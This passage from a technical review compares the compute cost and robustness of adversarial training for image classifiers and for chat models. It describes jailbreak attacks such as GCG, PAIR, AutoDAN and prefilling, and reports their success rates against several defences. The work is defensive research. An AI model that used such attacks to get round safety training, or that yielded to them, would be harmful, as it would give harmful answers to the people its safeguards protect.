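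TRADES has a similar aim, but it compares each attacked image with its own clean version. Optimal transport compares the whole set of attacked images with the whole set of clean ones, so it can match an attacked image of a ship with a clean image of a different ship if the classifier's outputs for those two are closer.

Finding the exact best plan is slow, because the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. Bouniot and colleagues use *entropic regularisation*, which adds a penalty, weighted by σ, for plans that concentrate the mass on a few routes. This makes a simple algorithm possible, known as the Sinkhorn iteration:

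1. Compute the cost C of matching every clean output with every attacked output, here the squared distance between them. With a batch of 128, this gives a 128 × 128 table.
2. Replace each entry with exp(−C/σ), so that cheap matches get large values.
3. Rescale each row so that it adds up to 1/128.
4. Rescale each column in the same way, which slightly disturbs the rows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both are nearly right. Bouniot and colleagues use 50 rounds.

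For the two piles of sand, with distance as the cost, the regularised plan sends 95% of the sand along the shorter routes when σ = 1 and 73% when σ = 3, so a larger σ spreads the sand more evenly across the routes.

The blurring makes even the distance from a pile to itself greater than zero. The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects for this by subtracting half of each pile's distance to itself:

$$S_\sigma(\alpha,\beta)=W_\sigma(\alpha,\beta)-\tfrac12 W_\sigma(\alpha,\alpha)-\tfrac12 W_\sigma(\beta,\beta)$$

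Each training step therefore solves three transport problems.

### The attack takes far longer than the transport

The cost table has 16,384 entries. With ten output scores per image, filling it takes about 164,000 multiplications. Each Sinkhorn round goes through the table twice, so 50 rounds take another 1.6 million. The three problems together take about 5.4 million multiplications.

A WideResNet-28-10 takes about 5.2 billion multiplications per image, or 670 billion for a forward pass on the batch. That is more than 120,000 times as many as the transport calculation. Doubling the batch quadruples the transport work and only doubles the network's, but the transport would match a single forward pass only at a batch of about 16 million images.

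The difference in running time is smaller, because the Sinkhorn rounds are hundreds of tiny operations that have to run one after another. If a GPU needs about 10 microseconds to start each one, the transport might take 3 to 10 milliseconds per batch. The rest of the training step would take about 0.9 seconds at the speed Gupta and colleagues measured on two V100s. The transport would take up a larger share of the time with a very small network such as a ResNet-20, but the attack should still take much longer.

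Bouniot and colleagues use seven attack steps, which take 14 units. The loss's forward and backward passes on both the clean and the attacked images take another 6. The total of 20 units is 18% more than the 17 for standard PGD-7 training and one fewer unit than TRADES would take with the same attack. As with TRADES, activation memory roughly doubles.

The longer training schedule adds much more computation than any of this. The WideResNet-28-10 models trained with other methods converged in 200 epochs, but Sinkhorn training took 400. Multiplying units by epochs gives 8,000 for Sinkhorn training and 3,400 for standard adversarial training, so the complete Sinkhorn run takes about 2.4 times as much computation. Bouniot and colleagues report no training times.

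To compare the methods, they average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero up to 16 or 30 levels:

| Dataset and network | Epochs, standard / Sinkhorn | Up to 16 levels, standard | Up to 16 levels, Sinkhorn | Up to 30 levels, standard | Up to 30 levels, Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 60 / 60 | 44.2% | 44.3% | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 200 / 400 | 49.4% | 51.9% | 31.5% | 35.1% |
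| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 200 / 400 | 27.3% | 29.7% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

At the usual perturbation budget of eight levels, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet reached 49.3% accuracy under ten-step PGD with Sinkhorn training, compared with 46.3% with standard training. Sinkhorn training also did better on CIFAR-10 in a separate test with a 2,000-step attack. This makes misleading gradients a less likely explanation for the gain, but there is no AutoAttack result.

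A gain of three points is modest for 2.4 times the computation. With ResNet-20, where both methods trained for 60 epochs, the average for perturbations of up to 16 levels barely changed. The gain came from larger perturbations, which people can see. Bouniot and colleagues say that an image's class becomes hard to recognise when perturbations exceed 30 levels.

A poor choice of σ can also make the results much worse. On CIFAR-100, the average up to 16 levels was 29.7% with σ = 1 but 4.2% with σ = 0.01. Bouniot and colleagues tried five values on each dataset, so the search took far more computation than the final run.

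### The hinge-regularised Wasserstein classifier

In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) use the function f itself as a classifier. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the class.

If f is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of L2 length d can change the score by at most d, so the score gives a guaranteed margin. For an image with a score of 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the decision. With more than two classes, Serrurier and colleagues train one such function per class, and the guaranteed margin is half the gap between the two highest scores. Computing this guarantee takes one forward pass, whereas randomized smoothing needs 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

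Training needs no attack either, because the limit on the slope already covers the worst case.

Maximising the Wasserstein formula alone gives a poor classifier. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the scores of the two classes overlapped even though a curve could easily separate them. The formula depends only on the average score of each class, so a few very high scores can make up for several on the wrong side. Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a *hinge* term, which penalises every image whose score isn't on the correct side by at least 1. With labels Y of 1 and −1, the loss is

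$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_-}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-Yf(x))\big]$$

where P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of images in the two classes. They prove that this is still an optimal transport problem, in which the plan may give extra weight to the closest pairs of images from opposite classes. Those are the hardest ones to tell apart.

### Keeping weights orthogonal

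A network is 1-Lipschitz if none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. The *singular values* of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input in different directions, so none of them may exceed 1. But if many are far below 1, each layer shrinks the differences between images and the final scores are too close together. Ideally all of them equal 1, which makes the matrix *orthogonal*.

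Ordinary weight updates destroy this property, so the code has to restore it at every training step. Serrurier and colleagues first divide the matrix by its largest singular value, then repeat the *Björck iteration* 15 times:

$$W \leftarrow W\left(I+\tfrac12\,(I-W^\top W)\right)$$

Each round replaces a singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Very small values take longer to approach 1, since they grow by only about half in each round. Starting from 0.01, a value reaches 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.9996 after fourteen, so 15 rounds is a reasonable choice.

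Each round takes two matrix multiplications. For a square matrix of width c, each one takes c³ ordinary multiplications, so doubling the width takes eight times as many. The backward pass also has to go through all 15 rounds, because the network uses the orthogonal weights while the optimiser updates the original ones.

The size of the overhead depends on how much other work the layer does. Consider a convolutional layer with c input and output channels, applied at P positions in each of B images. Its forward pass takes c²k²PB multiplications with k-by-k filters. Fifteen Björck rounds on the same weights, arranged as a matrix with c rows and ck² columns, take 30c³k². Backward passes double the extra work in both cases, so the relative overhead is

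$$\frac{30\,c}{P\,B}$$

Orthogonalisation is therefore cheap in the early layers of an image network, where there are few channels and many positions, and expensive in the last ones:

| Channels | Positions | Overhead, batch of 256 | Overhead, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 × 32 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 256 | 16 × 16 | 12% | 94% |
| 512 | 8 × 8 | 94% | 750% |

The same count gives an overhead of 83% when applied to all the layers of the CIFAR-10 network that Serrurier and colleagues used, with their batch size of 256. A training step therefore takes about 5.5 units, slightly more than in one-step adversarial training and about a quarter of a PGD-10 step. Almost half of the overhead comes from one fully connected layer with 8,192 inputs, which accounts for less than 1% of the network's ordinary arithmetic. Making that layer smaller would be an easy way to reduce the overhead.

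Storing 15 versions of the network's nine million weights for the backward pass takes about 0.5 GB, regardless of batch size. After training, the code can save the orthogonal matrices as ordinary layers, so predictions take no extra time.

### Measured overheads of 1-Lipschitz networks

Recent implementations are much faster than this count suggests. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that the default convolution in *Orthogonium*, their library of 1-Lipschitz layers, takes at most 13% longer than an ordinary one on ImageNet with a batch size of 256. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives a similar figure of 9.6% for a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

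Part of the improvement comes from building the layers in a better way. *Adaptive orthogonal convolution*, the method behind the 13% figure, builds a full-size filter from small orthogonal pieces. It also handles *strides*, which let a layer skip positions to shrink the image. Most earlier methods imitated a stride of 2 by rearranging the image into four times as many channels. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) estimates that this made orthogonalisation 64 times slower, because the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of channels.

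Large batches also reduce the overhead per image, because the code orthogonalises the weights once per update regardless of batch size. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained the same network with and without the constraint at several batch sizes and found the overhead "rather negligible" at large ones. When training uses several GPUs, one can orthogonalise the weights for all of them.

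The 1-Lipschitz constraint no longer rules out very large networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to billions of parameters on machines with eight H100 GPUs, and trains them about as fast as earlier, much smaller models. One of those earlier models, BRONet, needs complex numbers, which current software can't handle at low precision, so it uses more memory and computation than it would if low precision were supported.

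An overhead of 10% per step is less than any adversarial attack adds, but it doesn't account for longer training or larger datasets. Boissin and colleagues note that training for guaranteed robustness usually takes more epochs. According to the paper on adaptive orthogonal convolution, results also depend on model size and training time, and 1-Lipschitz networks often need massive datasets even for small problems. A network that needs eight times as many epochs, with 10% more computation per step, takes more computation in total than PGD-10 training on the normal schedule.

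### How robust are they?

Serrurier and colleagues compared their classifier with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The task was to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, and the perturbation limits are L2 lengths:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 2 | PGD, 5 | Carlini-Wagner, 2 | Carlini-Wagner, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 82.0% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
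| Hinge-regularised Wasserstein | 96.1% | 88.8% | 69.8% | 88.6% | 56.4% |

The Wasserstein classifier did better under both attacks and lost only two points of clean accuracy. At a length of 2, the two attacks gave almost the same result, which suggests that an attacker can rely on the classifier's gradients. The adversarially trained network fell from 82% to 32%, so it may have been trained against a weak attack or at an unsuitable budget. The test also used only 500 images and two classes.

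Guarantees on CIFAR-10 usually cover much smaller perturbations than PGD tests do. A common choice is an L2 length of 36/255, or 0.14, which is about a twelfth of the length of an eight-level change in every pixel value. Real robustness is higher than the guarantee, though. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), accuracy under AutoAttack exceeded the guaranteed accuracy by up to 4.5 points at 36/255 and up to 21.7 points at 255/255.

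The guarantee also depends on correct code. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that their correction for convolutional layers is an estimate rather than a strict limit. When Boissin and colleagues tested published layers, they found that one activation function could stretch distances by a factor of 1.41 because a constant was missing. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should check the singular values of the trained layers.

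### ARMOR: moving and reweighting the images

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) uses optimal transport to describe what the attacker may do. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can alter each image, but every image counts equally. The paper's method, *ARMOR*, also lets the attacker weight some images more than others.

The search for each perturbed image maximises its loss minus a transport cost. If that cost is zero within the perturbation budget and infinite outside it, this is the usual PGD attack. The reweighting comes afterwards. In one version, which measures changes in the weights with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, training minimises

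$$r\lambda+\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\lambda}\right)$$

over the network's weights and one extra number λ. Here Lᵢ is the loss of the i-th image after the attack, and r limits how far the attacker can go in total. Each image then counts in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/λ). If λ is 2 and two images have losses of 1 and 3, they get 27% and 73% of the weight.

This adds almost no computation. A batch of 128 needs only 128 exponentials and an update of λ, though other versions add a second number. Birrell and Ebrahimi call the increase marginal, and the pass count supports this. With the TRADES loss, a step should still take about 27 units.

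They tested ARMOR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at eight levels. *UDR*, a 2022 method, replaces the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty, and *MART* is a version of adversarial training that emphasises images the network gets wrong. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Loss | Original | With UDR | With ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.5% | 48.4% | 48.6% (with UDR) |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
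| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

ARMOR adds 2.7 points to TRADES and leaves its clean accuracy at 80.8%. That is a good gain for so little computation, although most of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper rather than new runs. The reweighting settings also need tuning. Weight averaging, which gave PGD a larger gain in the FastAT Benchmark, is simpler to try first.

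## What changes when the model is a language model

Pixel values lie on a nearly continuous scale, so an attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient directly. If a step moves a red value to 127.4, rounding it to 127 hardly matters. Text has no such scale, so an attack on a language model has to try many wordings, and each attempt takes a forward pass.

Most recent defences avoid this search by perturbing the numbers inside the model instead of the text. This takes hundreds of times fewer passes, but the measured saving in GPU-hours is only about 10 to 40 times. Models trained this way are still vulnerable to many text attacks. Adding paraphrased prompts to the training removes much of this vulnerability with little extra computation.

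These methods fine-tune a model that someone else has already trained, usually for a few hundred to 2,000 steps, so the total cost is small. The runs below that have published prices cost between $9 and $243.

### Why a gradient step doesn't land on a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each one into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Backpropagation can compute a gradient for an embedding just as it does for a pixel. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no token in the table, and the nearest token may be the one the attack started from.

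An attacker who can only type text must choose among real tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt.

The goal of training is also different for a chat model, which should refuse harmful requests whatever the attacker adds to them. Each harmful prompt in the training data comes with a safe answer and a harmful one, and training makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. The usual measure of robustness is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The counterpart of clean accuracy is how well the model handles harmless requests.

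### R2D2 and the cost of searching over tokens

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a chat model against a token search called GCG. Each search step needs one forward and one backward pass to get a gradient, then 512 forward passes to test candidates, so a full attack of 500 steps takes about 257,000 passes. R2D2 saves work by keeping old attacks and improving them five steps at a time. Five steps take 2,570 passes, compared with 20 for a PGD-10 attack.

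In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the passes for a whole R2D2 run. Each batch has 224 harmless examples and 32 harmful ones. R2D2 attacks only the harmful ones, but a batch still takes 82,816 passes, compared with 576 without the attack.

### Perturbing the embeddings instead

Xhonneux and colleagues' own method, *continuous adversarial training* (CAT), gives up the requirement that the attack must be real text:

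1. Look up the embeddings of a harmful prompt.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the change to each embedding within a small budget.
3. Train the model to refuse when it receives the perturbed embeddings.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This method is PGD-10 applied to embeddings instead of pixels. The attack runs only on harmful examples, which are about one in eight, so it roughly doubles the number of passes per batch. A variant, CAPO, trains only on harmful prompts and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Its attack multiplies the number of passes by six.

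| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Batches | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Time per batch on one A100 | 1,568 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |

Xhonneux and colleagues say their methods use much less compute than R2D2, by a factor of 299 for CAPO and 708 for CAT. But R2D2 also trains on ten times as many examples as CAT, so the ratio per example is about 69 for CAT.

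With a single attack step, CAPO needs 6 passes per harmful prompt instead of 24. On Gemma-2B, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% after one-step training, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. However, GCG was the only attack in this test. One-step training has a bad record with image models, so I would want to see results under other attacks before relying on it.

### Robustness of the two approaches

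Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2 with continuous training on versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. AutoDAN and PAIR are attacks that rewrite the prompt instead of searching token by token:

| Zephyr-7B | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Continuous training | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |

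R2D2 performs better only against GCG, the attack it trains on. It also made the model refuse requests such as "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful training prompts were commands in the same style.

The PAIR result is less secure because *MixAT* (2025) tested released versions of both models and found the opposite ranking. PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Both comparisons used only 40 harmful requests, but that can't explain such a large reversal. PAIR uses another language model to write its attacks, so differences in the set-up could matter a lot. These text attacks have no equivalent of AutoAttack's fixed settings, so success rates from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

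Continuous training also helped some models much less. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% against Mistral-7B, and with CAT it stayed at 40% against Phi-3-mini.

### Starting from a middle layer

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) perturbs the activations at a hidden layer. The layers below don't depend on the perturbation, so each backward pass can stop at the attacked layer. The forward pass can start there too if the code keeps the lower layers' output. An attack halfway up the network would then take about 1 unit per step instead of 2, where a unit is again the arithmetic of one full forward pass.

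In practice the saving can be much smaller. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied language models that classify text. Their LAT run on Llama-3.1-8B attacks layer 4 of 32 in eight steps and repeats the full forward pass at each one. By their formula, a training step takes 21.75 units, and stopping the backward passes early saves only 1.25.

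The stronger reason to use LAT is robustness. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the embeddings and four hidden layers of Llama-3-8B. "Prefilling" means that the attacker supplies the first words of the answer, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Training | Relative passes | GCG | Prefilling | MMLU |
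|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 1 | 3.9% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 9 | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Refusal training without any attack gives most of the improvement with one ninth of the passes. The remaining passes add three points against GCG and seven against prefilling, and lower the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

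He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation LAT requires by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model. They removed the 25% of feed-forward neurons that seemed to affect the loss least, then applied the perturbation to the full model. Removing 25% raised GCG's success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 26% to 33%, while removing half raised it to 89%.

Together with a very small set of trainable weights, this reduced arithmetic by 29.6% on average compared with LAT. But GCG succeeded more often than it did against LAT on all three models in the main test. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it succeeded 15% of the time instead of 2%. Running ordinary LAT with four attack steps instead of eight would save about 34% by the same formula, but He and colleagues don't report this obvious comparison.

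### Passes overstate the saving in GPU-hours

Different ways of measuring give very different answers to how much more R2D2 needs than continuous or latent training:

| Comparison | What it measures | R2D2 relative to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Passes, whole run | 708 times |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Time per batch | 490 times |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, embedding and latent attacks | Passes, whole run | 729 times |
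| Sheshadri and colleagues, embedding and latent attacks | GPU-hours | 36 times |
| *MixAT*, CAT | A100-hours | 10 times |
| He and colleagues, LAT | Arithmetic per example | 5 to 22 times |

Part of the gap comes from how GPUs work. The 512 candidates are independent, so a GPU can process many of them together, while PGD steps have to run in sequence. The candidates also share the original prompt, so software can process it once and reuse the result. He et al.'s version of R2D2 also searches less, testing 128 candidates per step and reusing a pool of finished attacks for many training steps.

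The timings are also inconsistent. At 1,568 seconds per batch, R2D2's 2,000 batches would take 871 hours on one A100, but *MixAT* cites 128 A100-hours from the original R2D2 paper. CAT would take 42 minutes at 3.2 seconds per batch, yet retraining it took 13.3 A100-hours. To estimate compute, I would rely on the complete runs and ignore the times per batch.

### Weights take up most of the memory

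In the WideResNet-28-10 estimate, activations took 2.3 GB while the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's averages took 0.4 GB. Language models reverse this. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in mixed precision typically needs 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight;
- 2 for its gradient;
- 12 for the optimiser's two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight.

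That comes to 112 GB before the model processes any text. Activations for a 256-token prompt might take about 1 GB, assuming 32 layers that each store 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token. A batch of eight prompts would need about 8 GB, less than a tenth of the 112 GB the weights need.

*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) remove most of this memory requirement. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. Only the adapters need gradients and optimiser averages. Xhonneux and colleagues also stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which takes 3.5 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. With adapters about 0.6% of the model's size, the total falls from 112 GB to roughly 4 GB, plus activations.

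Adapters hardly reduce the arithmetic, because every attack step still runs the whole model forward and backward. Skipping the frozen weights' gradients saves 1 unit in the weight update, so PGD-10 takes 22 units instead of 23.

Measured peak memory use is much higher than 4 GB. The MixAT method, described below, used 52 GB for Zephyr-7B and 198 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model. Activations and working space presumably account for much of this. He and colleagues' method, which trains a number of weights equal to at most 0.02% of the model's total, used 57 to 74% less peak memory than LAT with all weights trainable. This memory saving is a more convincing benefit than the method's saving in arithmetic.

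### Mixing paraphrases with continuous attacks

MixAT starts from a paraphrase of a harmful request in about half of its training batches, and from the plain request in the rest. It then perturbs the embeddings as CAT does. Generating the paraphrases with another language model costs less than $1 per run.

The results for Zephyr-7B include a strict measure, the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeds (counting the plain request as an attack). The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model still answers:

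| Training | GPU-hours | Price | GCG | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 (A100) | $9 | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 2.1 (H200) | $11 | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 16 (H200) | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases or embedding attacks alone does not work well, but training on the two combined cut the success rate of the combined attacks to 15%. Most of the benefit comes from training on both, since alternating between them without combining them gave a rate of 22.5%, a difference of three requests out of 40.

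Adding GCG, a token search attack, made training take nearly eight times as long, even though only 10% of the training samples used it, with 100 search steps each. Peak memory stayed at 52 GB. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same change raised the cost of training from $30 to $243 and memory from 99 to 120 GB, and lowered the success rate of the combined attacks from 15% to 5%.

Preparing all the attacks once, against the original model, avoids repeated searches but loses much of the benefit. With fixed attacks, the combined attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

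### More compute and larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round they used GCG to attack 200 new examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

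On a spam-filtering task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness but more computation, because each pass takes longer. Increasing model size without adversarial training didn't reliably improve robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found the same in Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

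Attackers benefit more from extra compute than defenders do. When Howe and colleagues doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than double to maintain a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and they suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

### When the training attack is too weak

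A training attack that takes little compute is useful only if the resulting robustness also holds against stronger attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weak evidence, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would produce with only four data points.

He and colleagues found a case where the transfer fails almost completely. In one task, the model decides whether two short strings match. The prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the ten tokens GCG adds are a large part of the input. GCG succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 88% after LAT and 4% after R2D2. The gap between the two defences was much smaller on spam emails of at least 100 tokens, where GCG succeeded 29% of the time after LAT and 11% after R2D2.

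Training against weak text attacks also gives limited protection against stronger ones. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against randomly chosen tokens and tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. Training on GCG, however, protected against BEAST, a weaker token search.

Training against a strong attack may not protect a model when the attacker adds text in a different place. Howe and colleagues trained models with attack tokens at the end of the prompt. When they moved the tokens to 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, but no model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the start.

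## Comparing methods at equal budget

A defence is worth its extra compute if it beats standard adversarial training run with the same total compute. Many of the comparisons in earlier sections can't show this because they fix the number of epochs, leave out tuning or use a weak attack.

Scaling laws for CIFAR-10 suggest that ten times the compute adds only two to four points to the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training, so a defence that reliably added five points for the same extra compute would be worth using. But a badly tuned baseline can score six points too low, which is enough to make an ineffective defence appear to improve robustness.

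### A procedure

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new defence is better than PGD-10 training.

1. Use the same network, training images, GPU and number format for both. Half precision stores each activation in two bytes instead of four, so a defence in half precision will seem to need less memory than a baseline in full precision.
2. Tune both methods with the same number of trial runs. The baseline should get weight averaging and early stopping too.
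3. Record the total GPU-hours, including trial runs and failures, as well as the peak memory and the number of runs.
4. Test both models with AutoAttack, then test the defence with an attack designed specifically for it.
5. Give standard adversarial training as many GPU-hours as the defence used in total. It can spend them on a wider network, more images or more attack steps.
6. Train each final model with at least three random seeds, and compare the difference in accuracy with the spread between seeds.

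The first four steps test whether the defence has any effect on a given network. The fifth tests whether it is a good use of compute, so the baseline may use a different network in that step.

The second step matters because tuning can improve standard adversarial training so much. In Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, weight averaging alone raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by six points. A new defence that beat plain PGD by three points would therefore still be three points behind PGD with averaging.

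The random seed affects one-step methods most. In the same benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM with random start on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds, compared with 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging. If each method is run only once, a one-step method could easily score higher than a better method by chance.

### Epochs, passes and hours

Comparing methods after the same number of epochs favours the one that does more work per epoch. The FastAT Benchmark compares methods this way, which puts the fast ones at a disadvantage. In the time that LIET, one of the best one-step methods, takes to train for 100 epochs, PGD could run for only 37. The benchmark has no 37-epoch PGD result, so there is no way to tell from it which method is better at equal time. A short PGD run might do well, since Gupta and colleagues got their best result from a shortened schedule.

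Pass counts are useful for planning, but they can't replace measured hours. By the count, GradAlign takes 3 times as much arithmetic as plain FGSM training and ELLE takes 2.8 times as much, whatever the image size. These are the times Pan and Yao measured:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Relative to N-FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet | Relative to N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 1 | 8,163 s | 1 |
| ELLE | 2,943 s | 1.5 | 19,270 s | 2.4 |
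| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 2.9 | 35,944 s | 4.4 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 3.6 | 28,573 s | 3.5 |

ELLE loses much of its speed advantage on larger images. Although GradAlign is described as a fast method, it takes 26% longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is about two points lower.

### When memory changes the batch size

A method that needs more memory may force a smaller batch, which changes the training as well as the speed. If a GPU can barely hold one network with a batch of 128, it can hold five jointly attacked networks with a batch of about 25. Each epoch then has five times as many weight updates, each based on fewer images, and the learning rate probably needs changing. To separate these effects from those of the defence, the baseline should also be run with the smaller batch and a learning rate chosen for that batch size.

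Sometimes a smaller batch saves little memory. FGSM-MEP-CS, another method in the FastAT Benchmark, used 21.2 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM. As with FGSM-PGI, the extra 16.6 GB is probably data stored for every training image. If so, the method wouldn't fit on a 16 GB card at any batch size.

### Prediction and certification

Training happens once, but a deployed model keeps making predictions. In the earlier estimate, PGD-10 training of one network for 155 epochs took the equivalent of 178 million forward passes. An ensemble of five such networks needs four more passes per image than a single network. For a service that classifies a million images a day, that adds 4 million passes a day, which equals the compute used to train one network after about 45 days.

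Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their boosted ensembles and suggest distillation, which trains one small network to imitate the ensemble. The small network might not inherit the ensemble's robustness, so this would need testing.

Certification by randomized smoothing takes far more computation per image. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying about 1,800 images takes as many passes as the training run above.

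### How a weak attack changes the ranking

In the FastAT Benchmark, a one-step method called SSAT reached 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, three points above FGSM with random start. Under AutoAttack, SSAT's accuracy was 38.3%, almost five points below FGSM's. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50 lowered SSAT's accuracy by only one point, so a longer PGD attack would not have revealed this weakness.

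AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, because it uses the same settings for every model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, therefore restricts which kinds of model it accepts. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites researchers to submit *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness.

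*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of adaptive attacks. It tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the reported accuracy of every one, although most of the original papers had already included some form of adaptive attack.

### An ensemble that fell from 48% to zero

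One of the thirteen was ADP (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which trains an ensemble of networks and rewards differences between their predictions. An ensemble of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

Two of the original results already looked suspicious. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4% and an adversarially trained model only 27.8%, even though the ensemble had never trained on attacked images. PGD also did less damage than BIM, an almost identical attack that starts from the clean image instead of a random point.

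Both attacks used ten steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget, so they could move each pixel value by at most the full budget. That is just enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the clean image, where BIM starts. PGD starts from a random point, and it can't reach the edge if that point is on the opposite side of the clean image. This would explain why PGD did worse than BIM.

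Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| With the Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
| With repeated Brendel-Bethge attacks | 0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the clean image. It can therefore succeed where PGD gets stuck near its starting point.

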